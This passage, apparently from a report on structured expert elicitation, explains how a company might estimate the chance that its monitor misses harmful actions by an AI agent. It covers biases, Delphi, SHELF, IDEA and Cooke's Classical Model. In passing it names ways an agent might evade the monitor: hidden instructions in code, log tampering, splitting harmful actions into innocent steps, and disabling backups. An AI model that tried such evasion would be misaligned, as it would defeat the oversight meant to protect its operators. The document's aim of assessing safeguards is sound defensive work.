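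Just as people overestimate deaths from homicide and underestimate deaths from diabetes, experts judging the monitor will probably overestimate the risk from clever attacks that everyone in the field has read about, such as an agent hiding instructions in innocent-looking code. They might underestimate the risk that a logging service silently drops one record in a thousand, so that the monitor never sees the actions in those records.

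Since warnings fail, some researchers correct the numbers afterwards. A common formula replaces a stated probability *p* with

*p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

where a γ above 1 pushes answers away from 50% and toward the nearer end of the scale. Researchers who applied it to data from more than 2,000 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament found that it improved the pooled forecasts. But a correction that is gentle in the middle of the scale is drastic near the ends. With γ = 1.5, 30% becomes 22%, while 1% becomes 0.1%. A company that borrowed its γ from questions about elections would be dividing its experts' miss probability by ten on the strength of evidence about quite different numbers.

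### What the list leaves out

Engineers often analyze failures with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the failure and branches into its possible causes. The last branch is usually "all other causes". For the monitor, the branches might be the agent hiding the action among harmless ones, the agent tampering with the logs, the monitor misreading the code, and all other causes.

If someone deletes a branch of a fault tree, such as the one about logs, its whole probability should move to "everything else". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing from a tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.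 The experiment supported the first explanation most broadly. Unclear categories added to the error where the tree's designers could not eliminate them, and Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the error to trust in the designer.

This is a problem for the estimate of *s*, the chance that a real attempt resembles the staged ones, because 1 − *s* is an "everything else" branch. If the engineers put 1 − *s* at 20% and the right figure is 40%, the overall miss probability rises from 10.8% to 20.6%, using the earlier miss probabilities of 1% on staged attempts and 50% on others. It seems sensible to have experts write down further causes before they judge this branch, since the difficulty is in thinking of them, but this can't help with causes that none of the experts can think of.

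### How the list divides the possibilities

Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was shown as two separate branches. Fox and Clemen describe a more general version of this in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They think people typically start by giving every listed possibility the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. For example, people asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to give a probability too close to one half, because the answer is yes or no. If they are asked which day will be hottest, their probability for Sunday tends to be too close to one seventh.

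*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model of this kind, in which a stated probability mixes the equal share with the person's real support for the event:

stated probability = *w* × equal share + (1 − *w*) × belief

Suppose an engineer believes that the monitor would miss 5% of attempts, and *w* is 20%. If the form offers two options, "flags in time" and "fails", the engineer gives failure a probability of 14%. If it splits failure into "flags too late", "flags the wrong action" and "never flags", the engineer's probabilities for the three add up to 19%. If it splits success into three stages and keeps failure as one option, the answer is 9%. The form's design can therefore double the stated probability of failure even though the engineer's belief stays the same.

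In this model, even a small *w* greatly inflates small probabilities. If a person believes an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance and *w* is only 2%, the answer they give when there are two options is about 1%, a hundred times higher than their belief.

Subtraction partly solves this problem. If the engineer answers two separate yes-or-no questions, "will it flag late or never?" and "will it never flag?", the same equal share inflates both answers, and an analyst can remove it by subtracting one from the other. But for a belief of 1 in 10,000, the engineer would have to distinguish 1.02% from 1.01%, which no one does. A more practical check is to give different experts lists that divide the possibilities differently and see how far apart their totals are.

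Another popular remedy is to break the question into parts, estimate the probability of each, and multiply, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. Wright and his co-authors report an experiment in which probabilities that researchers calculated from people's simpler judgments were no better calibrated than the ones people gave directly. The calculated probabilities are consistent with the rules of probability, but any bias in the parts carries over into the product.

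### Ignoring a rare event until someone asks

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris write that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about the event. If so, eliciting a probability changes the belief it is supposed to measure.

People neglect rare events partly because many of them have never seen one. Suppose the monitor misses one action in a hundred, and each of five engineers has watched it handle 50. The chance of seeing no miss in 50 is about 61%, so on average three of the five will never have seen the monitor fail. The other two will have seen a miss rate of at least 2%, even though none of the five has made a mistake.

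An analyst then reads the same engineers a page about an agent that disables the backups at night while the duty officer is asleep. The scenario is now easy to imagine, and the engineers may judge it more probable for that reason alone. The evidence that people overweight rare events calls for some caution, because much of it comes from choices between gambles, and someone who pays too much for a lottery ticket may still know the odds.

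A few people do not show the second effect at all. According to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, between five and eight superforecasters gave a probability of exactly zero on each of four extinction questions in the institute's tournament. Some of them may have been rounding. If an expert gives a zero for a safety layer, the analyst should ask whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion, since the two would justify very different decisions.

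It is uncertain whether people can tell such small probabilities apart. The institute planned to test skilled forecasters on simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probabilities, and to ask the forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. By 2024, Karger had evidence from a few hundred people that some formats gave more accurate answers about unlikely events than others, but he did not know whether the result would hold up.

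### Ranges that are too narrow

When people give a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, it usually does so much less often. For a miss probability, this overconfidence also lowers the mean, which is the best single estimate. If an engineer's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 1%, 3% and 10%, a standard approximation for the mean weights the middle number by 0.63 and each of the others by 0.185, giving 3.9%. If the engineer should have been less sure and said 0.3%, 3% and 30%, the median would still be 3%, but the mean, and so the chance of a miss on the next attempt, would nearly double to 7.5%.

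An analyst can ask for a range by fixing the probability and asking for the value ("what miss rate are you 95% sure it is below?"), or by fixing the value and asking for the probability ("how likely is it that the miss rate is below 10%?"). Researchers who compared the two found the first more reliable and recommend it especially for spotting good forecasters, though they thought the procedure needed work to help people understand it and avoid mistakes. The gain in reliability is modest, since an expert can be consistently overconfident. Asking the engineer to describe how the miss rate could turn out to be 30% before giving the upper number may do more, although it also encourages the engineer to overweight vivid scenarios.

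### Whether expertise helps

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public. Wright and his co-authors reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts and laypeople on judgments of risk, and found little evidence that the experts judged differently or more accurately.

Some experts, such as American weather forecasters, give well-calibrated probabilities. For some kinds of weather, these forecasters beat the statistical methods available to them. The review suggests this is because they make forecasts constantly, soon find out whether they were right, and cannot affect the weather. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but were no better than laypeople at judging how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention.

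Feedback can also mislead. The review borrows the example of a busy waiter who decides which customers look mean, gives them worse service, and then feels vindicated when they tip poorly. Engineers who run a monitor get similarly distorted feedback. They investigate the actions it flags, so they learn about its successes and false alarms, but they learn about a miss only if the damage shows up some other way. An engineer could therefore run monitors for ten years and grow more confident without becoming better calibrated.

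The company can partly fix this by having people closely examine a random sample of unflagged actions. Engineers could then practice estimating the miss rate for everyday problems, such as careless deletions, and check their estimates against what the reviewers find. They would learn little about an agent that tries to stay hidden, because the reviewers might miss the same things as the monitor.

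### Too good or too bad

If the monitor really misses only 1 in 100,000 attempts, flattened scales, equal shares and detailed stories of sabotage would all lead experts to overstate that figure, and the company might scrap a good monitor or pay for layers it does not need. If the monitor would miss 80% of attempts by a determined agent, flattening would instead make it look better than it is. Omitted causes, narrow ranges and unnoticed misses also make a layer look too good, and these are the errors that could get an unsafe system deployed. They may partly cancel the overstatement, but the company can't count on that when a change of format can move an answer by a factor of 200.

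Experts' own interests can bias their estimates even when their arithmetic is sound. The people who know the monitor best are usually the ones who built it. Their launch will be delayed if they say it misses half of all serious attempts, whereas an estimate of one in a thousand will look right for as long as no attempt occurs. Outsiders have interests too. For example, a firm that sells security testing does better if the monitor turns out to be weak.

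People's interests can also affect who joins a panel. Karger said that three superforecasters turned down the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and would rather do crossword puzzles or read. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they wanted to spend the time reducing the risks.

One tested remedy is to pay people for predicting what a well-chosen group will say. According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and had them all forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. One group had no incentive to be accurate, another earned money under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for matching the forecasts of superforecasters, which they could not see. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the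 unpaid group.

The company could pay its engineers in the same way for predicting the answers of outside specialists who have studied the monitor and gain nothing from its launch. But an engineer who knows of a weakness the outsiders will overlook would then earn more by ignoring it in the prediction, so the company would also have to ask its engineers separately what the outsiders are likely to miss.

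## How do formal elicitation protocols work?

Suppose the invented company calls a meeting and asks its engineers how often the monitor would miss a harmful action. The head of the monitoring team speaks first and says one time in a thousand. The other engineers may anchor on that number and be reluctant to contradict their boss, so someone who privately thought one in ten may say one in two hundred. Afterwards, nobody can tell what each person believed before the meeting, or why.

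Three widely used protocols, Delphi, SHELF and IDEA, reduce this problem by having each expert answer alone before hearing anyone else's number. They differ in how much the experts may talk afterwards, and in whether the experts agree on a final number or a formula combines their answers.

### Preparing the panel

The company first has to choose its experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends inviting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. It recommends accepting anyone who can understand the questions, because credentials are a poor guide to who judges well. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements from Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of days when the water would be warmer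 than 28°C. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. When participants recommended experts, they named more than twice as many men as women. But the typical man's 80% ranges contained the true value only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the typical woman, whose ranges were slightly wider.

The company has reason to look beyond the people who built the monitor, for example to those who maintain its logs or have attacked similar systems. But most of the participants had a background in ecology, so the company can't conclude that panelists need no relevant background. The panel can also be small. In the reef study, randomly formed groups of five to nine people were on average about as accurate as all 58 people who finished.

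Experts on a panel usually receive the same file of existing evidence, so that they don't disagree merely because they have read different things. But they may anchor on the figures in it, so Hemming and colleagues advise in their guide that organizers withhold background information until the experts have given a first estimate.

Someone outside the panel should try out the questions, since the people who wrote them already know what they mean. Even then, some ambiguity may remain. The agencies that collect the reef data had checked the 14 questions for clarity, and two still turned out to be ambiguous. The experts also need training in giving probabilities and ranges. They can practice on questions whose answers will be known within days, such as next week's weather, to find out whether their ranges are too narrow before the real elicitation.

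Finally, the organizers record each expert's reasons. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision Making* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, a British body that assesses medical treatments. Companies used expert judgment in 23 of them, but only four gave details such as the questionnaire or a transcript. If the monitor's owners keep only a final number, nobody can later check whether an expert who gave 0.5% assumed that the logs were complete.

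### Delphi

In a classic Delphi study, experts communicate only through a facilitator. Each expert sends in an estimate, ideally with reasons, and the facilitator returns a summary of the group's answers without names. The experts can then revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats. Anonymity protects a junior engineer who disagrees with the head of the team, and it lets the head change position without embarrassment.

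The rounds traditionally continue until the answers converge, but there is no established definition of consensus. Soares and colleagues report that, for single numbers, researchers have accepted anything from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids the problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and combining the answers with a formula. In one such study, three melanoma specialists estimated how often the cancer would spread to the brain. After reading each other's anonymous estimates and reasons, they revised their own, and the researchers averaged the results.

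Convergence can be misleading, because an engineer who believes 10% and sees that most of the group said about 1% may move to 3% without having learned anything about the monitor. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that answers in Delphi studies may converge without becoming more accurate, and that improvement seems to depend on experts seeing each other's reasons. Misunderstandings are also harder to clear up when experts can't question one another.

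### SHELF

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, brings the experts together with a facilitator. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the steps:

1. The experts learn the basics of probability and practice on a toy problem.
2. They tell the group about their interests, expertise and sources of evidence, which alerts the facilitator to possible bias.
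3. Each expert gives a minimum and maximum, then a median, then quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability). Starting with the extremes makes experts less likely to anchor on a best guess and give a range that is too narrow.
4. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's numbers and shows the curves to the group.
5. The experts discuss their differences and agree on one curve.
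6. The facilitator tells them what the curve implies, such as a one-in-ten chance that the monitor misses more than 15% of attempts. If they don't believe it, they change the curve.

Experts who disagree strongly are unlikely to agree after one meeting, so the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The engineer who built the monitor may still privately think that it misses 0.5% of attempts, but can accept that an observer who had also heard from outside testers would give some weight to a miss rate of 20%. This question lets experts keep their own opinions and makes it harder for them to argue from self-interest.

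The agreed curve need not be an average of the experts' individual curves. Williams and colleagues used SHELF to help plan a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. For two of the quantities, the experts discussed published data and then put more probability on low values than any of them had individually.

The main danger is false agreement. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus may make the final range artificially narrow, and that an experienced facilitator is needed to prevent this with the imaginary observer. But the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, who developed SHELF, think an untrained facilitator who follows their documentation carefully should be able to do a competent job.

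### IDEA and the four-step question

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts research the question and answer it privately, see each other's answers under codenames, and discuss them with a facilitator. They then give a second private answer, and an analyst combines these second answers with a formula. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, so an engineer who keeps quiet in front of the boss can still give a different estimate privately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) follows IDEA because there is little data on harm from AI systems. Murray and colleagues have tested their method mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks.

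To elicit a quantity, the facilitator asks four questions in a fixed order. The company could word them like this:

> Imagine 1,000 seriously harmful actions by the agent in the next year.
>
> 1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of these actions that the monitor would fail to flag before harm is done?
> 2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
> 3. What is your best guess?
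> 4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes first so that they think about how the monitor could do unusually well or badly before they have a best guess to defend. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage useless ranges such as 0 to 1,000. In earlier research, letting experts state their own confidence reduced overconfidence compared with demanding a 90% range. The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own range, which is rarely what people mean.

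The analyst then converts all the ranges to a common level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%. If *L*, *U* and *B* are an expert's lowest, highest and best estimates, *C* is their confidence and *S* is the common level, then:

new lowest = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new highest = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Stretching the range linearly works badly near zero. Suppose an engineer gives a lowest number of 5, a highest of 50 and a best guess of 20, and is 50% confident that the range contains the true number. The converted 80% range is −4 to 68. The monitor can't miss −4 actions, so the analyst cuts the range off at zero. The range then includes a perfect monitor, though the engineer never suggested one. Stretching the range by ratios instead would give about 2 to 87. Hemming and colleagues intend the converted ranges mainly for comparison during the discussion, and encourage experts to correct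 any that misrepresent their beliefs.

The protocol also does not specify whether a "best guess" is a mean, a median or the most likely value. The company needs the mean, which can be well above the other two for a miss probability. The analyst should estimate a mean from each expert's whole range before combining the answers. This requires extra assumptions about the shape of the distribution, or extra questions for the experts.

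For the probability of a one-off event, the experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. They skip the fourth question because they would have to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest and highest probabilities of a one-off event are not clearly defined, and ask for them mainly to make people think harder about the best estimate. Asking about 1,000 imagined actions avoids this difficulty, although the engineers may struggle to picture them.

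### Does discussion make experts more accurate?

Discussion clearly helps when someone has misread the question. In one group of reef experts, all but one expected divers to count 0.5 starfish or fewer per two-minute survey, but the remaining expert's answer was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion the average fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. In one such error recorded in the study's notes, a participant answered 60, apparently because they had confused the number of starfish with the percentage of coral cover, and later changed the answer to 0.6.

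It is harder to show that discussion helps people who have understood the question. In the reef study, 36 of the 44 participants who revised a best estimate became more accurate overall, and the typical participant's revisions were improvements 67% of the time. Changes in the group averages were improvements only 52% of the time, although six of the eight groups improved slightly overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time after discussion, up from 69%.

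Hanea and colleagues studied a tournament in which 150 people used IDEA to forecast world events. Most of those who revised their forecasts made them more accurate. People who posted more comments and shared more sources were also more accurate, though keen participants may simply be better forecasters. Ranges narrowed after the discussion, but active participants did not have narrower ranges than others. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing each other's ranges, rather than the arguments, made people more confident. They also found little sign that people with narrower ranges were more accurate, so at least some of the added confidence may have been unjustified.

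Neither study had a control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same question twice.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the Classical Method, which averages experts' separate answers but gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions individually and then again as a group using SHELF. The SHELF answers did best on the two scoring rules that apply to a whole distribution. The Classical Method had the lowest squared error of the median, at 14.7, compared with 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for an equal-weight average.

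SHELF had an advantage in this comparison because the specialists were answering the questions for the second time and had a facilitator to explain them. With so few experts and questions, the result is weak evidence for either method. It does suggest that a company can still get reasonable answers if its experts cannot find a time to meet.

### Evidence about small probabilities

These studies provide very little evidence of how well the protocols work for probabilities of one in a thousand or less. The tournament used a version of the Brier score, which barely changes with differences between small probabilities. The reef researchers chose a logarithmic measure to emphasize errors of scale, but before taking logarithms they converted each answer to a position between the lowest and highest answers and added one. If the answers about starfish ran from 0 to 60, an estimate ten times the true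 value of 0.14 would have added only about 0.009 to an error score that could reach 0.3.

The motor neurone study comes closest, because four of its ten seed questions asked for a number of people per 100,000. Only on these four were one specialist's answers far from those of the other two, possibly because the scale was unfamiliar, and they moved closer after the group discussed them. The Classical Method used the answers given before the discussion and gave this specialist no weight. Without those four questions, this specialist would have received the largest weight of the three. An expert who knows a system well but has trouble with small numbers can therefore look ignorant, and the scoring may miss this problem even when it can be found through discussion.

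*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of global catastrophes and called for wider use of Delphi and related methods. But it compared the methods informally, on qualities such as rigor and ease of use, because nobody can check such estimates against outcomes. Comparing protocols is difficult even for ordinary quantities. According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), busy specialists must carry out complex tasks with unfamiliar tools, and a study needs enough specialists to separate the effect of the method from differences between people.

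A protocol also can't supply knowledge that the experts lack. Soares and colleagues suggest that elicitation may not be worthwhile if experts know too little to narrow the range of plausible values, as with infection rates for a new virus. The engineers might also know too little when they estimate how the monitor would handle attacks unlike any they have staged.

### Combining the answers

Suppose experts A, B and C finish their final round with mean miss probabilities of 2%, 20% and 0.5%. The company has no seed questions to justify unequal weights, so it weights the experts equally, but it still has to choose a formula for combining their estimates.

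The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, or 7.5%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.0204, 0.25 and 0.0050. The cube root of their product is 0.0295, which corresponds to a probability of 2.9%. The formulas also respond very differently when one expert's answer changes:

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
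|---|---|---|---|
| A 2%, B 20%, C 0.5% | 7.5% | 2% | 2.9% |
| B says 40% instead | 14.2% | 2% | 3.9% |
| C says one in a million instead | 7.3% | 2% | 0.17% |
| C says zero instead | 7.3% | 2% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean makes sense when experts disagree about how the monitor works. Suppose B thinks the agent could split a harmful action into innocent-looking steps that the monitor checks separately, and the others think it couldn't. If one of the three is right and the company has no idea which, the chance of a miss is 7.5%. Almost nine-tenths of this comes from B's estimate, so B's reasoning deserves the closest look. But a single careless answer can dominate the mean. If nine experts say one in 100,000 and the tenth says 1% because it sounds small, the mean is about one in a thousand.

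The median is useful when extreme answers are probably mistakes, such as a percentage typed into the wrong box. But it would stay at 2% even if B said 90%, which would be a serious problem if B had found a real flaw in the monitor. With three experts, the median is also just one person's opinion.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have studied the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If all the experts learn something that halves their odds, the pooled odds also halve, so the company gets the same result whether it pools the answers before or after the news. But very low answers strongly affect the pooled odds, and a single zero makes them zero, which is partly why Williams and colleagues used arithmetic averaging in their study.

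For a safety layer, the arithmetic mean seems the best default, because a good discussion should already have exposed most slips, and the remaining disagreement is likely to be about how the layer could fail.

Analysts face a similar choice when they pool ranges. In IDEA, they usually average the low numbers, the best guesses and the high numbers separately. If one expert is sure that the miss probability is between 1% and 3%, and another is sure it is between 19% and 21%, this gives a range of 10% to 12%, which both experts consider impossible. Averaging their probability distributions instead would keep both possibilities, with half the probability on each. *The IDEA Protocol and Performance Weighting for Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides, cites an analysis in which averaging the numbers was statistically accurate in only 18 of 33 studies and tended to produce overconfident ranges. In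 their guide, Hemming and colleagues recommend averaging the numbers because it is simple, but acknowledge this kind of criticism.

The choice of formula can matter more than another round of discussion. Suppose one more round brings B down to 15% and C up to 1%, a substantial change by the standards of the reef study, where the typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates. The arithmetic mean would fall from 7.5% to 6%, whereas switching to the median would lower the pooled estimate from 7.5% to 2% even if nobody changed their estimate. If the company deploys the agent only when the pooled miss probability is below 5%, the monitor fails under the arithmetic mean and passes under the other two formulas, both before and after the extra round. The company should therefore choose its formula before it sees any answers, and give the decision-maker the three individual estimates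 as well as the pooled one.

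## How do questions with known answers decide whose judgment counts?

Equal weights gave the invented company a pooled miss probability of 7.5%, mainly because expert B said 20%, while A said 2% and C said 0.5%. If the company knew which of the three was the best judge, it could give that person more weight. Reputation is a doubtful guide to who that is. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) cite criticism that weighting experts by citations often excludes people from industry and gives inaccurate results. To trace how steel moves through the US economy, they instead weighted eight experts by their answers to seed questions, which have known answers. One such question might be what fraction of US pig iron Indiana consumed in a given period.

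The standard way to turn experts' answers to such questions into weights for their judgments is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), it was a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and analysts have also used it for civil aviation and earthquake safety.

The company first needs good seed questions. Williams and colleagues pass on the advice that questions about the future are better than ones about the past, and that questions from the experts' own field are better than ones from a neighboring field, though harder to write. The company could plant 200 careless deletions in next month's code and ask the experts how many the monitor will flag, or ask how many of next week's alerts will be false alarms. Suppose it writes 20 such questions, and the experts give their 5%, 50% and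 95% quantiles for each.

### The calibration score

An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers to a question into four bins: below the low number, between the low and middle numbers, between the middle and high numbers, and above the high number. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in these bins with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). With 20 questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

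Once the answers are in, the analyst works out *s*, the share of true values that fell in each bin, and measures how far *s* is from *p* with a quantity called relative information:

I(*s* | *p*) = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

This is zero if the shares match exactly, and grows as they diverge. The analyst multiplies it by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of questions, because the same mismatch is stronger evidence with more questions.

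Suppose expert B's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight true values fell outside B's 90% ranges when only two should have. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the relative information is 2 × 0.2 × ln(4) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(2/3) = 0.311. Multiplying by 40 gives 12.45.

If the questions are independent, a well-calibrated expert's statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (the shares of any three bins determine the fourth). The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least as high as the one observed. B's score is about 0.006.

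| Expert | Counts in the four bins | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 |
| C | 8, 2, 2, 8 | 54.5 | 0.000000000009 |

C's ranges were so narrow that they missed 16 of the 20 true values. A's perfect score also took some luck. A well-calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1, so the average is about 0.5.

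The p-value measures how well the data support the hypothesis that an expert's probabilities are accurate. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, emphasizes that it is not meant for rejecting experts. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% did badly by this measure, scoring below 0.05.

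### The information score

The second score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's probability is spread evenly within each bin, and the analyst compares the result with a distribution that is flat over the whole interval. If *r*ₖ is the fraction of the interval that bin *k* takes up, the information for that question is

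Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ)

and the information score is the average over all the questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. Giving 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and halving that range again to 45, 50 and 55 scores only 1.76. The true value affects this score only through the interval, so anyone can get a high one by giving very narrow ranges.

For small numbers, the choice of scale can change which expert gets the higher information score. Suppose the answer to a question is a rate, and the interval runs from 0.005% to 25%. One expert gives 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and another gives 8%, 10% and 12%. On an ordinary scale, the first expert scores 3.4 and the second 1.3, although the first expert's high number is a hundred times the low one. On a logarithmic scale, which the Classical Model also allows, the first scores 0.33 and the second 2.5. The analyst chooses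 the scale, and for miss probabilities the logarithmic one seems closer to what people mean by a precise estimate.

### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Suppose A's information score is 1.0 and B's is 1.5. A's weight is then 1 × 1.0 = 1, and B's is 0.006 × 1.5 = 0.009. C's weight is negligible however narrow C's ranges are. The pooled miss probability is

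(1 × 2% + 0.009 × 20%) / 1.009 = 2.2%

compared with 7.5% under equal weights. With the company's 5% limit for deployment, the seed questions have reversed the decision.

The calibration score dominates the product by design. It often differs between experts by several factors of ten, so Cooke calls it "fast" and the information score "slow". The information score mostly matters for comparing experts who are about equally well calibrated. But a few questions can change the calibration score a lot. Eight of the 20 true values fell outside B's ranges. If two of those eight had landed inside, making the counts 3, 7, 7 and 3, B's calibration score would have been 0.105 instead of 0.006, and the pooled miss probability would have been 4.4%, twice as high.

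The full model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Cooke includes the cut-off because his proof that honest answers earn the best expected score in the long run relies on it. The proof doesn't determine the cut-off's value, so the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the value that gives the pool the highest combined score. In the example, the choice is in effect between A alone, which gives 2.0%, and A with B, which gives 2.2%.

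In real studies the cut-off often leaves one or two experts with almost all the weight. Cooke insists that the others have not been rejected, because the remaining experts already capture their input. This is plausible if everyone is estimating a quantity from the same kind of knowledge, but less so if one expert knows of a weakness that nobody else has noticed.

A common variant recalculates the weights for each question, using the width of the expert's range on that question instead of their average width over all the seeds. An engineer who knows little about log tampering can then give a wide range on that question and count for less there. But the variant also gives more weight to anyone who is overconfident on a particular target question, so it works only if experts can tell which questions they know little about.

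### Seeds that share a cause

The chi-square calculation treats 20 seed questions as 20 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose most of the company's questions are about how many planted errors the monitor will flag in different teams' code, and an update then makes the monitor worse everywhere. That single surprise would push the true counts below many of the experts' ranges, and experts who had judged their uncertainty well would look badly calibrated.

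This is hard to avoid because the most relevant questions tend to resemble one another. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, Barons and Aspinall (2019) asked ten specialists how prices would change in ten categories of food, and used past food price changes as seeds. They point out that fruit and vegetables depend on the same weather, meat and dairy share the cost of feed, and all food prices depend to some extent on oil. If these links also affected the past prices, the seeds were relevant but partly redundant.

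Calleo estimated how much seed questions repeat each other in three studies where experts estimated the same kinds of quantity for several regions and periods. In the study of political violence, for example, experts answered eight questions about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region.

| Study | Seed questions | Independent questions they are worth | Range under other assumptions |
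|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

The simplest correction is to divide each expert's statistic by the ratio of the actual number of questions to the effective number, before looking up the p-value. If the company's 20 questions are worth only 10, B's statistic falls from 12.45 to 6.2, and B's calibration score rises to about 0.10. B's weight becomes 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15, while A's remains 1. The pooled miss probability is then

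(1 × 2% + 0.15 × 20%) / 1.15 = 4.3%

which is almost double the uncorrected figure. C still counts for practically nothing. The correction also makes the cut-off matter, since leaving B out would bring the estimate back down to 2.0%.

The estimate is now close to the company's 5% limit, and the size of the correction is uncertain. For the political violence study, Calleo's divisor ranges from 1.42 to 2.60, depending on which features of the questions count as shared and how far the dependence can reach. In the company's case, a divisor of 1.42 would give a pooled miss probability of 2.8%, and 2.60 would give 6.0%, so whether the monitor passes could depend on an assumption about the seed questions.

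The data can't fully show whether that assumption holds, because every expert is judged against the same true values. If most of those values turn out higher than B expected, B may be biased, or one shared event may have raised them all. Calleo suggests using historical records of the same quantities to distinguish between these explanations, but a company with a new monitor will have few such records.

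Adding more questions of the same kind does not help much either. In Calleo's simulations with strongly dependent seeds, the usual calculation gave a score below 0.05 to 14% of perfectly calibrated experts when there were 10 questions, and to 68% when there were 100. Both figures should have been 5%. In Calleo's model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent seeds. The company would do better to choose questions whose answers have different causes, for instance by mixing alert counts with repair times and the results of outside security tests.

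Correcting the weights by counting the seed questions as half their actual number moved more than 5% of the weight in 44% of the 45 published studies, but changed the top-weighted expert in only 9%. In simulated panels, pools with corrected weights forecast new quantities about as well as uncorrected ones, or slightly worse. The usual calculation penalizes every expert too much, but it penalizes miscalibrated experts the most, so its errors did little harm in those panels. The correction matters more for a company that compares its pooled estimate with a fixed limit, because a modest change in weights can reverse the decision.

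### Do the weights work on new questions?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they scored the pools on the same seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in all but one study. This is weak evidence, because the method chooses its cut-off to do well on those questions.

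The decision theorist Robert Clemen had raised this problem earlier in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), where he asked how the method performs on questions that played no part in setting the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue in the critique. Researchers could answer it directly with the true values for the target questions, but these rarely become available, so they set the weights with some of the seed questions and test the pool on the rest.

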